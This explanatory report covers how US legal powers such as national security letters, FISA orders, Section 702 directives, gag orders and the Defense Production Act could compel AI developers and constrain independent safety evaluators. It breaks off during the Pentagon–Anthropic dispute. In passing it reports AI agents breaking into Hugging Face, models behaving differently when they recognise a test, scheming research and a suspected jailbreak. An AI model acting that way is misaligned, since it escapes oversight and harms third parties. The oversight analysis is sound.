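# Government compulsion of AI companies and independent safety oversight

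## How outside safety checks on AI companies work, and how a government can reach them

Government compulsion of AI companies means using legally binding demands, backed by penalties, to make a company hand over information, change or withdraw a product, or keep quiet. In independent safety oversight, outsiders test the companies' models, read their internal records and publish what they find. This work depends on what the company is allowed to show them and what they are allowed to publish. A government can restrict both, sometimes without the public learning of it.

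Developers are the few companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator is any outside body that tests a developer's models or its safety practices. Developers also test their own models, but the public cannot easily check the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They accept that many details should stay confidential, and they propose the method used in financial auditing, in which independent experts read the private material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

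### Who does the checking

The best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, studies what AI agents can do unaided and whether they might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who trained it. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, released in 2023. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the near-final one. Companies have since given evaluators deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" that a model writes while working towards an answer.

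Embedded evaluators place staff inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and question the people who make them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, by which time it might already have done damage inside the company. Much of the risk also lies in the monitoring and procedures around a model, which a test of the model alone will miss. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

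The practice is only months old. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The engagements are short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

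Commercial firms have also entered the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Faculty, the consulting company's specialist AI business, is in charge of testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Governments also run their own evaluators. The two that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Singapore has an institute too. A government institute has an advantage over evaluators that depend on the developer's goodwill, because it does not need that goodwill, but it answers to ministers or officials and so is not independent of the state. The types of evaluator also overlap. For example, METR partners with UK AISI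 and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

Developers can also test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and that some people thought the idea was unlikely to survive the competition between them. A rival has the skill to run these tests but also has an interest in the result.

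### Access by permission

Most outside safety checks happen because a developer allows them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Researchers without a contract are bound by the same terms of service as ordinary customers. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on seven large developers, Kevin Klyman and colleagues found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside safety research. Companies often blocked it through their terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

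The developer controls outside access to a closed model, but evaluators can test a model without the developer's involvement if its weights, the learned numbers that make it run, are free to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past work that includes tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement.

A developer can reduce or withdraw anything it grants outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to offer anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On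 Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is right about formal power but understates publicity, which is the leverage evaluators do have, because a developer that throws out an evaluator must expect to explain why.

A few governments are starting to require by law outside checks that had depended on companies' permission. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research newsletter. The European AI Office can already request documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints.

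### Independence and how an evaluator loses it

Independence here means that an evaluator is free to get the evidence it needs, reach its own judgement and publish that judgement. An evaluator can lose any one of these freedoms and keep the other two.

Access is often the first thing to be restricted, because the contract settles it before the work begins. In August 2026 METR published an inquiry into how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to MINT Research, the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but the scope agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Apollo's pilot has met a similar limit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI narrowed the work, perhaps so much that Apollo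 will be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

Judgement is harder to observe, because outsiders cannot tell a sincere opinion from a convenient one. The standard warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. No comparable failure has come to light among AI evaluators, but some of the conditions for one exist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to examine it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credits, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees.

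Despite those ties, METR has disagreed with Anthropic in print. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of another risk report.

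An outside evaluator can have good access and independent judgement but still be unable to publish key evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data and freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

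### What a government can demand

In each of these cases, the developer set the limit, by contract or with money. A government can impose similar limits by law. Its demands fall into four kinds.

A government can require an AI company to hand over information, such as a customer's conversations, internal test results or a model's weights. It can require the company to do or change something, such as building a way in for investigators, supplying a model or weakening a safeguard. It can order the company to withdraw a product or cut off a group of users. It can also impose a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that a demand exists or what it contains, which usually accompanies another kind of demand.

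*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid problems in complying. This order to stop providing access became public, but a demand for information may not if it comes with a gag order.

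All four are compulsion only where the law binds the company and breaking it carries a penalty. A request is not compulsion, at least formally. In September 2026, both the White House framework for AI testing and the accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators were voluntary. The government can also use contracts to put pressure on a company. When the US government designates a company a supply chain risk, it shuts the company out of some government work, so the company loses business without being told to do anything.

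In practice, the difference between a request and an order is not always clear. RUSI argues that a company that has just received such a designation has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access, and the June order showed that governments can command what companies now offer freely. The distinction still matters because a company can lawfully decline a request and can usually talk about it.

Compulsion can also help overseers. The Illinois audit requirement and the European AI Office's powers over documents and models are both binding on developers, and their terms are public. RUSI contrasts this with a US arrangement for testing models before release, which is voluntary but applies above a classified threshold.

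### Why governments want secrecy

Officials have serious reasons to keep some demands secret. The most obvious is that suspects who learn of an investigation can undermine it. In late 2025, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. If investigators asked a developer for such a group's records and the group found out, it would abandon its accounts, destroy what it could and move to another model.

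A demand can also reveal the source of the information behind it. An owner who sees an order naming their obscure account will know that somebody pointed to it, and may work out whether the source was an informant, an intercepted message or an allied intelligence service. Disclosure can also be risky when a demand concerns a flaw in a model. The dispute behind the June order concerned a suspected jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and a full public explanation might have shown others how to do it.

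Speed also matters because notice, argument and a hearing can take weeks, while an attacker can exploit a flaw within hours of finding it. The June order came three days after Anthropic launched one of the models in question.

Developers and evaluators also rely on secrecy, for reasons similar to the government's. Anthropic withholds safety information that could help malicious actors. When AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, tested a Google model in the summer of 2026, it used encrypted hardware so that Google could not see the test questions. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass. A government institute with classified questions about weapons or hacking has at least as good a reason to hide them.

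These arguments support keeping specific information secret for limited periods. The need to protect an investigation weakens once the suspects know about it, and urgency is a far better reason to act before a hearing than to never hold one. Neither reason justifies keeping an evaluator with a security clearance unaware of an order that changes the system under test. RUSI's objection is similarly narrow. It accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a few officials are increasingly deciding who may use it on terms that nobody else can see.

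### Four routes from a demand to the overseer

A government can affect an evaluator without targeting it. The table lists the four ways a government demand can affect oversight, the kinds of demand that can lead to each, and the aspect of independence that each weakens.

| Route | Kinds of demand | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is under an order and cannot tell the evaluator | Hand over information, or do or change something, plus silence | Access to a relevant fact, and so a sound judgement |
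| The evaluator is under an order itself | Hand over information, stay silent | Publication |
| The evaluator loses access | Stop doing something | Access |
| The developer or evaluator grows cautious | Any of the four, or merely the prospect of one | Frank judgement and publication |

If a government secretly orders a developer to weaken a safeguard for one agency's use, an outside evaluator could test the ordinary version, find that the safeguard works and publish that result. The report would be accurate about that version, but a reader who assumed it described everything the company runs would be wrong. An evaluator embedded in the company has closer access and is more likely to notice the weakened version, but the law may then bar it from publishing what it found.

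A government also has reason to approach evaluators directly. METR's exercise in early 2026 gave it private information from four competing developers, so a single demand to METR could in principle reach material from all of them. An evaluator under a gag order would have to either publish a report with an unexplained gap or publish nothing. At government institutes, by contrast, official secrecy rules cover staff from their first day.

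A government order can cut off outside evaluators' access as a side effect. The June order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. On its face, it would also cover a British evaluator or a foreign researcher at an American one. An official may not need an order. If access depends on the developer's permission, a private request to the developer can end it, and the developer can give whatever reason it likes.

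Caution is the hardest of the four to prove because it leaves no written record. According to RUSI, while Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public over the use of its models, OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with the US security establishment. They may have feared the same treatment, or just wanted the contracts. Evaluators have similar things to lose, since some have begun to orient their work towards national security agencies, whose cooperation they need to develop their methods. An evaluator in that position may drop a critical paragraph without any official asking it to.

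## US secret demands for information and the gag orders attached to them

American investigators have four main ways to make a technology company hand over information about its users and keep the demand secret. The FBI can send a national security letter (NSL) on its own authority. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a secret court can issue an order aimed at one target, and the executive branch can issue directives under Section 702. In ordinary criminal cases, prosecutors can ask a judge to add a gag order to a warrant or subpoena. Congress wrote most of these laws with telephone and email companies in mind, so it is not always clear how they apply to AI developers, and even less clear for evaluators.

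### National security letters

A national security letter (NSL) is an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without going to a judge. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) traces the power to a 1978 law on bank records, under which banks could refuse the FBI's requests and often did. In 1986 Congress made compliance compulsory and gave the FBI a similar power over communications companies, which is now 18 U.S.C. § 2709. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress let the FBI seek records about people who were not suspected foreign agents if the records were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying.

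The FBI director signs the letter or delegates the job to senior headquarters officials and the heads of field offices. The signer must certify in writing that the records are relevant to such an investigation, and the letter must identify a particular person, account or telephone number. The FBI can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records, but not the contents of messages. The statute also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", and the FBI has sometimes relied on that phrase to ask for more, although the Justice Department's own legal advisers concluded in 2008 that it can demand only the listed records. The power is most useful early in a case, when an agent has an account name and needs to know who uses it, but does not yet have enough evidence for a warrant.

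To impose a gag order, an FBI official must separately certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may then tell only the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves, and the ban applies to them too. The company would normally need the FBI's approval to tell an evaluator. Anyone who knowingly breaks the ban in order to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison.

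The statute sets no end date for gag orders. Under procedures it adopted in 2015, the FBI reviews each order three years after the full investigation began and again when the investigation closes, and lifts the order unless one of the listed harms is still likely. If an investigation stays open for ten years, the FBI has no scheduled review between the third year and the tenth.

A company can ask a federal district court to cancel the letter if compliance would be unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. It can challenge the gag order more simply, by notifying the government that it objects. The government then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the order in place, and it may show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees. The judge must uphold the order if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms.

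### Why the Ninth Circuit upheld the gag orders

Much of this procedure exists because recipients sued. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received an NSL in 2004 and had to sue as "John Doe" because the gag order covered his identity. The district court held that the law authorised "coercive searches effectively immune from any judicial process" and that the gag provision violated the First Amendment. Congress added judicial review in 2006. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York put the burden on the government to justify a gag order once a recipient objects. Merrill could not publish the FBI's full list of demands until 2015.

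The telephone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare brought the leading case on the present law. A district judge in San Francisco struck down the gag provision in 2013, and Congress amended it in 2015 while the government's appeal was pending. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the amended version in *In re National Security Letter*. Its ruling binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based.

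The judges agreed with the companies that the gag orders had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, because they forbid speech on a particular subject. The government therefore had to show a compelling interest and a restriction no wider than that interest needs. National security plainly counted as a compelling interest, so the dispute was over whether the restriction was too wide. The companies objected that they could not reveal even that they had received a letter, and that the silence could last indefinitely. The court answered that the FBI must assess the danger case by case, that a recipient can go to court, and that a judge can make the government justify the order again at regular intervals. It also relied on the FBI's scheduled reviews.

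The companies also argued that the law lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under *Freedman*, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, the court must decide quickly, and the government must start the case and carry the burden of proof. The Ninth Circuit found that the 2015 law provides these safeguards, so it did not decide whether an NSL gag order needs them.

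The reasoning is otherwise sound, but it assumes that recipients will object. A company that receives a letter about a stranger's account has little to gain from going to court, and the stranger does not know there is anything to challenge.

### What the published numbers show

Congress also expected public statistics to discourage abuse. Bellon and colleagues tested that idea by collecting everything published about NSLs. They combined the government's statistics with transparency reports from 55 American companies and 360 letters that recipients had published after their gag orders ended. They then put these sources into a common format and compared them.

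Of the 55 companies, 41 gave figures for national security letters (NSLs), and 13 of those said they had never received one. The other 28 could give only a range, because the law allows companies to report the letters only in broad bands. Telephone companies reported the most, in bands as high as 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The list includes Google, Microsoft and Facebook but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has no data on companies whose main business is AI.

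The researchers found mistakes in the official figures. The government had published two different totals for the requests made in 2021, 39,214 and 31,825, and the higher one was 23% too high. A figure for 2019 had two digits swapped. Officials accepted both corrections. In an appendix to the study, the researchers wrongly state that the FISA court approves NSLs.

Companies published only 0.3% of the letters that the FBI issued from 2015 to 2020, and all but two of the published letters in the collection came out after the 2015 reforms. The researchers estimated the length of each gag order from the gap between a letter's issue and its publication. These gaps seem to shrink over the years, but this may be because recent letters with long gag orders have not been published yet. A letter issued in 2022 with a four-year gag order, for example, would first appear in 2026. The researchers showed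 that this effect can make the measured average fall even if the true average never changes. The published letters may also be unrepresentative of the other 99.7%.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has the latest official counts. The FBI issued roughly 9,000 to 11,000 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 total appears to be 8,865, the lowest of the three years, with 29,203 requests for information. One letter can contain several requests, and one person can be the subject of several letters, so neither figure is a count of people.

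### FISA court orders

FISA orders can cover the contents of communications, and a judge reviews the application first. Under Title I of the Act, which covers electronic surveillance, a federal officer swears to the facts and the Attorney General approves the application. One of the eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then considers it, hearing only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must include the target's identity or description, the communications sought, the period of surveillance and the steps for protecting Americans' information. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the account or place to be monitored.

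In an emergency, the Attorney General can begin surveillance before a judge approves it. The executive can also conduct surveillance for up to a year without a court order if it monitors only channels used exclusively by foreign powers. A public chatbot would almost never meet that condition.

ODNI counted 278 orders in 2025 under Title I and the related powers that require probable cause. They covered about 606 targets, of whom 49 were "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. In January 2025, the court rejected an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each account or place it wanted to watch. The ruling became public in July.

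The court can also order companies to help. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1805, it can direct a communications carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to give the government all the information, facilities or technical assistance needed for the surveillance. The government pays for the help, and the recipient must keep the operation secret and store any records of it under security procedures the government approves.

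The government can surveil an American for up to 90 days before it must apply for renewal, and the court can allow longer periods for foreign targets. The duty of secrecy has no comparable time limit. Title I doesn't list the people a recipient may tell about an order, so that depends on the order and the security procedures. It also has no dedicated procedure for challenging an order, so a company that objects must either ask the court to change the order or refuse to comply and risk contempt.

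Another part of FISA, Title V, once let the government seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence investigation, which could have included a company's internal safety reports. That version expired in March 2020, except for investigations already under way and offences that had already begun. For newer cases, the power covers only transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. ODNI counted three Title V orders in 2025, all under the old version.

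### Section 702 directives after the law expired

Under Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, the court approves the rules of a surveillance programme but not its individual targets. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want and how agencies will choose targets and handle the results. If the court approves, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI target foreigners outside the United States by email address, telephone number or similar identifier. The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect messages between Americans and the foreigners they target.

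The Attorney General and the Director then send written directives to the companies that hold or carry the communications. A company must immediately provide whatever information, facilities or assistance the collection needs, and must keep the collection secret. Again, the statute sets no end date for the secrecy and doesn't list people the company may tell. In return, the company receives payment and protection from lawsuits. It can ask the FISA court to change or cancel a directive and can appeal the ruling. If it refuses, the government can ask the same court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

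The programme is far larger than traditional FISA surveillance. ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. The government has a substantial case for it. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports officials' claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information the programme collects.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress first extended it to 30 April. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported a second extension, to 12 June. Congress did not agree on a further extension, and the law expired on that date.

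The surveillance continued after the lapse because a transition clause keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants stronger privacy protections, had pointed out before the lapse that the FISA court approved new one-year certifications on 17 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the clause also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, their right to challenge a directive and the court's power to enforce it. The court interpreted a similar clause the same way in 2008, in a case where Yahoo was resisting demands under the law that preceded Section 702. Papers released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day.

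It is less clear whether officials can send a first directive to a company that had none when the law lapsed. The government could argue that the certification is still in force and lets officials issue new directives. A company could reply that the clause preserves only directives already issued. Until the certifications expire, this question could matter to an AI developer that the agencies had not yet approached.

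Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by 20 November 2026. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress takes over. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reform, such as a warrant requirement. If Congress does nothing, collection under the current certifications ends on 17 March 2027, and the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target.

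### Gag orders on ordinary warrants

Criminal investigators use a different law, the Stored Communications Act. They can obtain basic account details with a subpoena, without a judge's approval. To obtain the contents of an account, they normally get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime. Federal investigators have used such a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user in a child exploitation case that became public in October 2025.

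To stop a company from disclosing a demand, investigators must apply to a court for a gag order under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b), even when the demand is a subpoena that no judge has seen. The judge must grant the order on finding reason to believe that disclosure would endanger somebody, lead a suspect to flee, put evidence or witnesses at risk, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The order forbids the company to tell "any other person" about the demand. The statute makes no exception for lawyers, although the orders themselves often do.

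The gag order lasts as long as the judge thinks appropriate. Microsoft sued the government in 2016, saying that it had received almost 2,600 gag orders in 18 months and that about two thirds had no end date. The Justice Department then told prosecutors to ask for a year or less except in unusual cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit. The department can change that policy without Congress.

A company can ask the court to lift or narrow the gag order on First Amendment grounds, but it may have to hand over the data first. In January 2023 Twitter received a warrant for Donald Trump's account, with a gag order lasting 180 days. Twitter wanted the court to rule on the gag order before it complied with the warrant. The judge refused to wait and fined the company $350,000 for missing the deadline. A federal appeals court upheld both the fine and the gag order.

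### Is a developer a covered provider, and is an evaluator?

All the instruments except the Title I order depend on the kind of service the recipient runs. Under the older definitions, an "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages, while a "remote computing service" offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network.

A chatbot fits the definition of a remote computing service well, because a user sends text to the developer's computers, which process it and usually store it. It is harder to call a chatbot a communication service, because the user is writing to the company's own machine. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service by dealing with passengers through its website, and a developer could make the same argument. That argument is weaker if the product also lets users write to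 one another, as ChatGPT does in group chats.

The distinction matters most for NSLs. Section 702 and § 2705(b) cover both kinds of service, but § 2709 mentions only communication services. A developer therefore has a plausible argument that the FBI cannot use an NSL to obtain records of a pure chatbot, but a much weaker argument against a 702 directive or a warrant. A company that expects to lose, or wants good relations with the FBI, may never test the NSL argument in court.

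Congress widened the Section 702 definition in April 2024. The FISA court had ruled in 2022 that the definition did not cover one company, reportedly a data centre operator, and the review court agreed in 2023. The amendment added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or could. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Critics warned that the wording could cover a landlord, a cleaner or a repair firm. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the type of company in the court case, but Congress did not put that promise in the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and add a warrant requirement.

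Most evaluators fell outside the older definitions because they do not offer the public a messaging, storage or processing service. The 2024 wording comes closer to covering some of them. An embedded evaluator provides a service and may have access to the developer's servers, and none of the exemptions applies to it. The definition also includes a provider's employees, custodians and agents, which might cover embedded staff. On a literal reading, the government could direct such an evaluator to help with surveillance and keep that help secret. Doing so would break the Justice Department's promise, and officials would seldom have reason to, because the developer has better access to the same data.

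Title I orders can reach parties outside the provider definition. The FISA court could name an evaluator as an "other specified person" if its help was necessary to surveil an approved target. Again, the developer would usually be the more useful recipient.

### What the demands reach

The table shows what each instrument can obtain from a developer, assuming that the developer is a covered provider.

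| Material | NSL | Title I order | Section 702 directive | Warrant with a § 2705(b) gag order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and length of service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers | No | Yes, for a foreign power or its agent | Yes, for a foreigner abroad | Yes, with probable cause |
| Internal safety findings | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
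| Model weights and design | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Prompts can reveal more than ordinary email because people describe their plans, health and work to chatbots in detail. Each of these demands starts with a customer or a surveillance target, but a developer's own safety reports and model weights are normally neither a customer's records nor a target's messages.

There are exceptions. If the FBI suspected an employee of stealing model weights for a foreign government, a Title I order could cover that person's work account, including any safety findings in it. An evaluator's tests may also be exposed if it uses an ordinary account, because its prompts and the model's answers are stored on the developer's servers as customer data. British evaluators are foreigners abroad, and "foreign governments and related entities" is an approved category for Section 702. The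 statute does not exclude collecting correspondence between a developer and UK AISI, although the alliance between the US and the UK makes that unlikely.

The duty of technical assistance might require a developer to help watch a user by copying that person's prompts to an agency or keeping conversations it would otherwise delete. An evaluator checking the company's privacy controls could then reach a wrong conclusion. An order to change how a model behaves would be much harder to justify, because the assistance must be necessary for the surveillance and disrupt the service as little as possible. A secret demand of this kind is therefore more likely to hide surveillance of users from an evaluator than to hide a dangerous capability.

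Prosecutors can still get safety findings in other ways. A federal grand jury can subpoena a developer's internal documents, but the rules of criminal procedure generally do not require the company to keep the subpoena secret. Unless a court orders otherwise, the developer may tell its evaluators about it.

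## US powers to make a company supply or change its technology

National security letters, FISA orders and warrants let the government get information about users, but they are poorly suited to changing how a model behaves. No US statute clearly lets an agency order a developer to retrain a model or remove its safeguards. Two old laws come closest. The All Writs Act lets a judge order a company to help carry out a warrant, and the Defense Production Act lets the government move its own orders ahead of other customers'. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it later declared the company a supply chain risk instead.

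### The All Writs Act and the Apple dispute

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their own jurisdiction. A court can use it only to support a case it already has, so investigators first need something like a search warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed the help. The company was a regulated utility that used the same recording devices itself, and the FBI paid the company for its work.

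In 2016 the Justice Department tried to use the Act to make Apple write new software. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December, and the FBI had a locked iPhone that one of them had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and forced a growing delay between guesses. On 16 February a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI get round both features and enter guesses electronically. Apple could comply by making a version of its operating system that ran only on that phone. It would have to sign the software, because iPhones reject system software without Apple's cryptographic signature.

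Apple asked the judge to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, but said the larger burden would come later, when prosecutors asked for the same help with other phones and criminals tried to steal the tool. It also argued that computer code is speech, so a court could not force it to write and sign code that went against its views on customers' security. The government replied that the burden was small for a company of Apple's size, that the order covered one phone, and that nobody would read the software as a statement of Apple's opinions.

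No court settled the argument. The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and asked Pym to withdraw her order. In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request in a drug case, reasoning that Congress had considered imposing such duties on companies like Apple and had not done so. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal after someone supplied the passcode. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists for help before going to court, and that one of their contractors was already about 90% of the way to a solution.

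An order to remove an AI model's safeguards would be harder to defend than the order to Apple. A judge might make a developer preserve or decrypt a suspect's conversations, because that would help carry out a warrant. A less restricted model for the military would not help carry out any warrant, so the All Writs Act would not apply. Even within an investigation, courts have limited how far an order can damage a product. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit ruled under the wiretap law that the FBI could not listen in through a car's emergency assistance system, because this disabled the service for the driver. A developer could object on similar grounds to an order that degraded its model.

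The public knows about the San Bernardino order because the government chose to litigate it publicly. Courts can seal such orders, and prosecutors said Apple had helped extract data from phones at least 70 times before.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its central power lets the government place "rated" orders, which a company must accept and fill before other customers' orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these a year, most of them routine. Anyone who wilfully refuses one faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act also protects a company from liability if filling a rated order makes it break another contract.

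In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors prioritize ventilators, which it had never sold. This is the government's best precedent for demanding a product new to the company, but it is limited because General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a partner and did not challenge the order in court.

The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, not continuous supervision of a new technology. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024,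 but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Mandatory reports would have helped officials check developers' claims, but would have helped outside evaluators less because the Act allows the government to keep the answers confidential.

The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. The extension that applied during the February dispute was due to run out on 30 September 2026, so any new order under them after that date depends on a further extension. The Pentagon would still have options if the powers lapsed. When the Act lapsed during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, the Pentagon kept placing priority orders under other laws, including the one on military conscription.

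Whether the Defense Production Act could apply to an AI model's safeguards depends on what the government orders. It could order a model that the developer already sells, but without the usual limits on use. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The developer would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the exception covers only ordinary commercial terms, such as payment, or the Commerce Department could direct the company to accept the order anyway.

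An order for a retrained model would have a weaker legal basis. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which may include a version of its model without safeguards. The government would point to the Act's broad wording, which covers services as well as goods, and to the ventilators. The developer would answer that Congress gave the president power over who gets served first, not over how companies design their products. The developer could also revive Apple's free speech argument. EFF, a digital rights organisation, applies that argument to AI, saying that forcing a company to rewrite code to remove a model's guardrails compels it to express something different. That objection is much stronger against retraining than against a change in contract terms. No court has decided either question.

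### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based mostly on undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

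Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They allowed many other sensitive uses, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the two limits.

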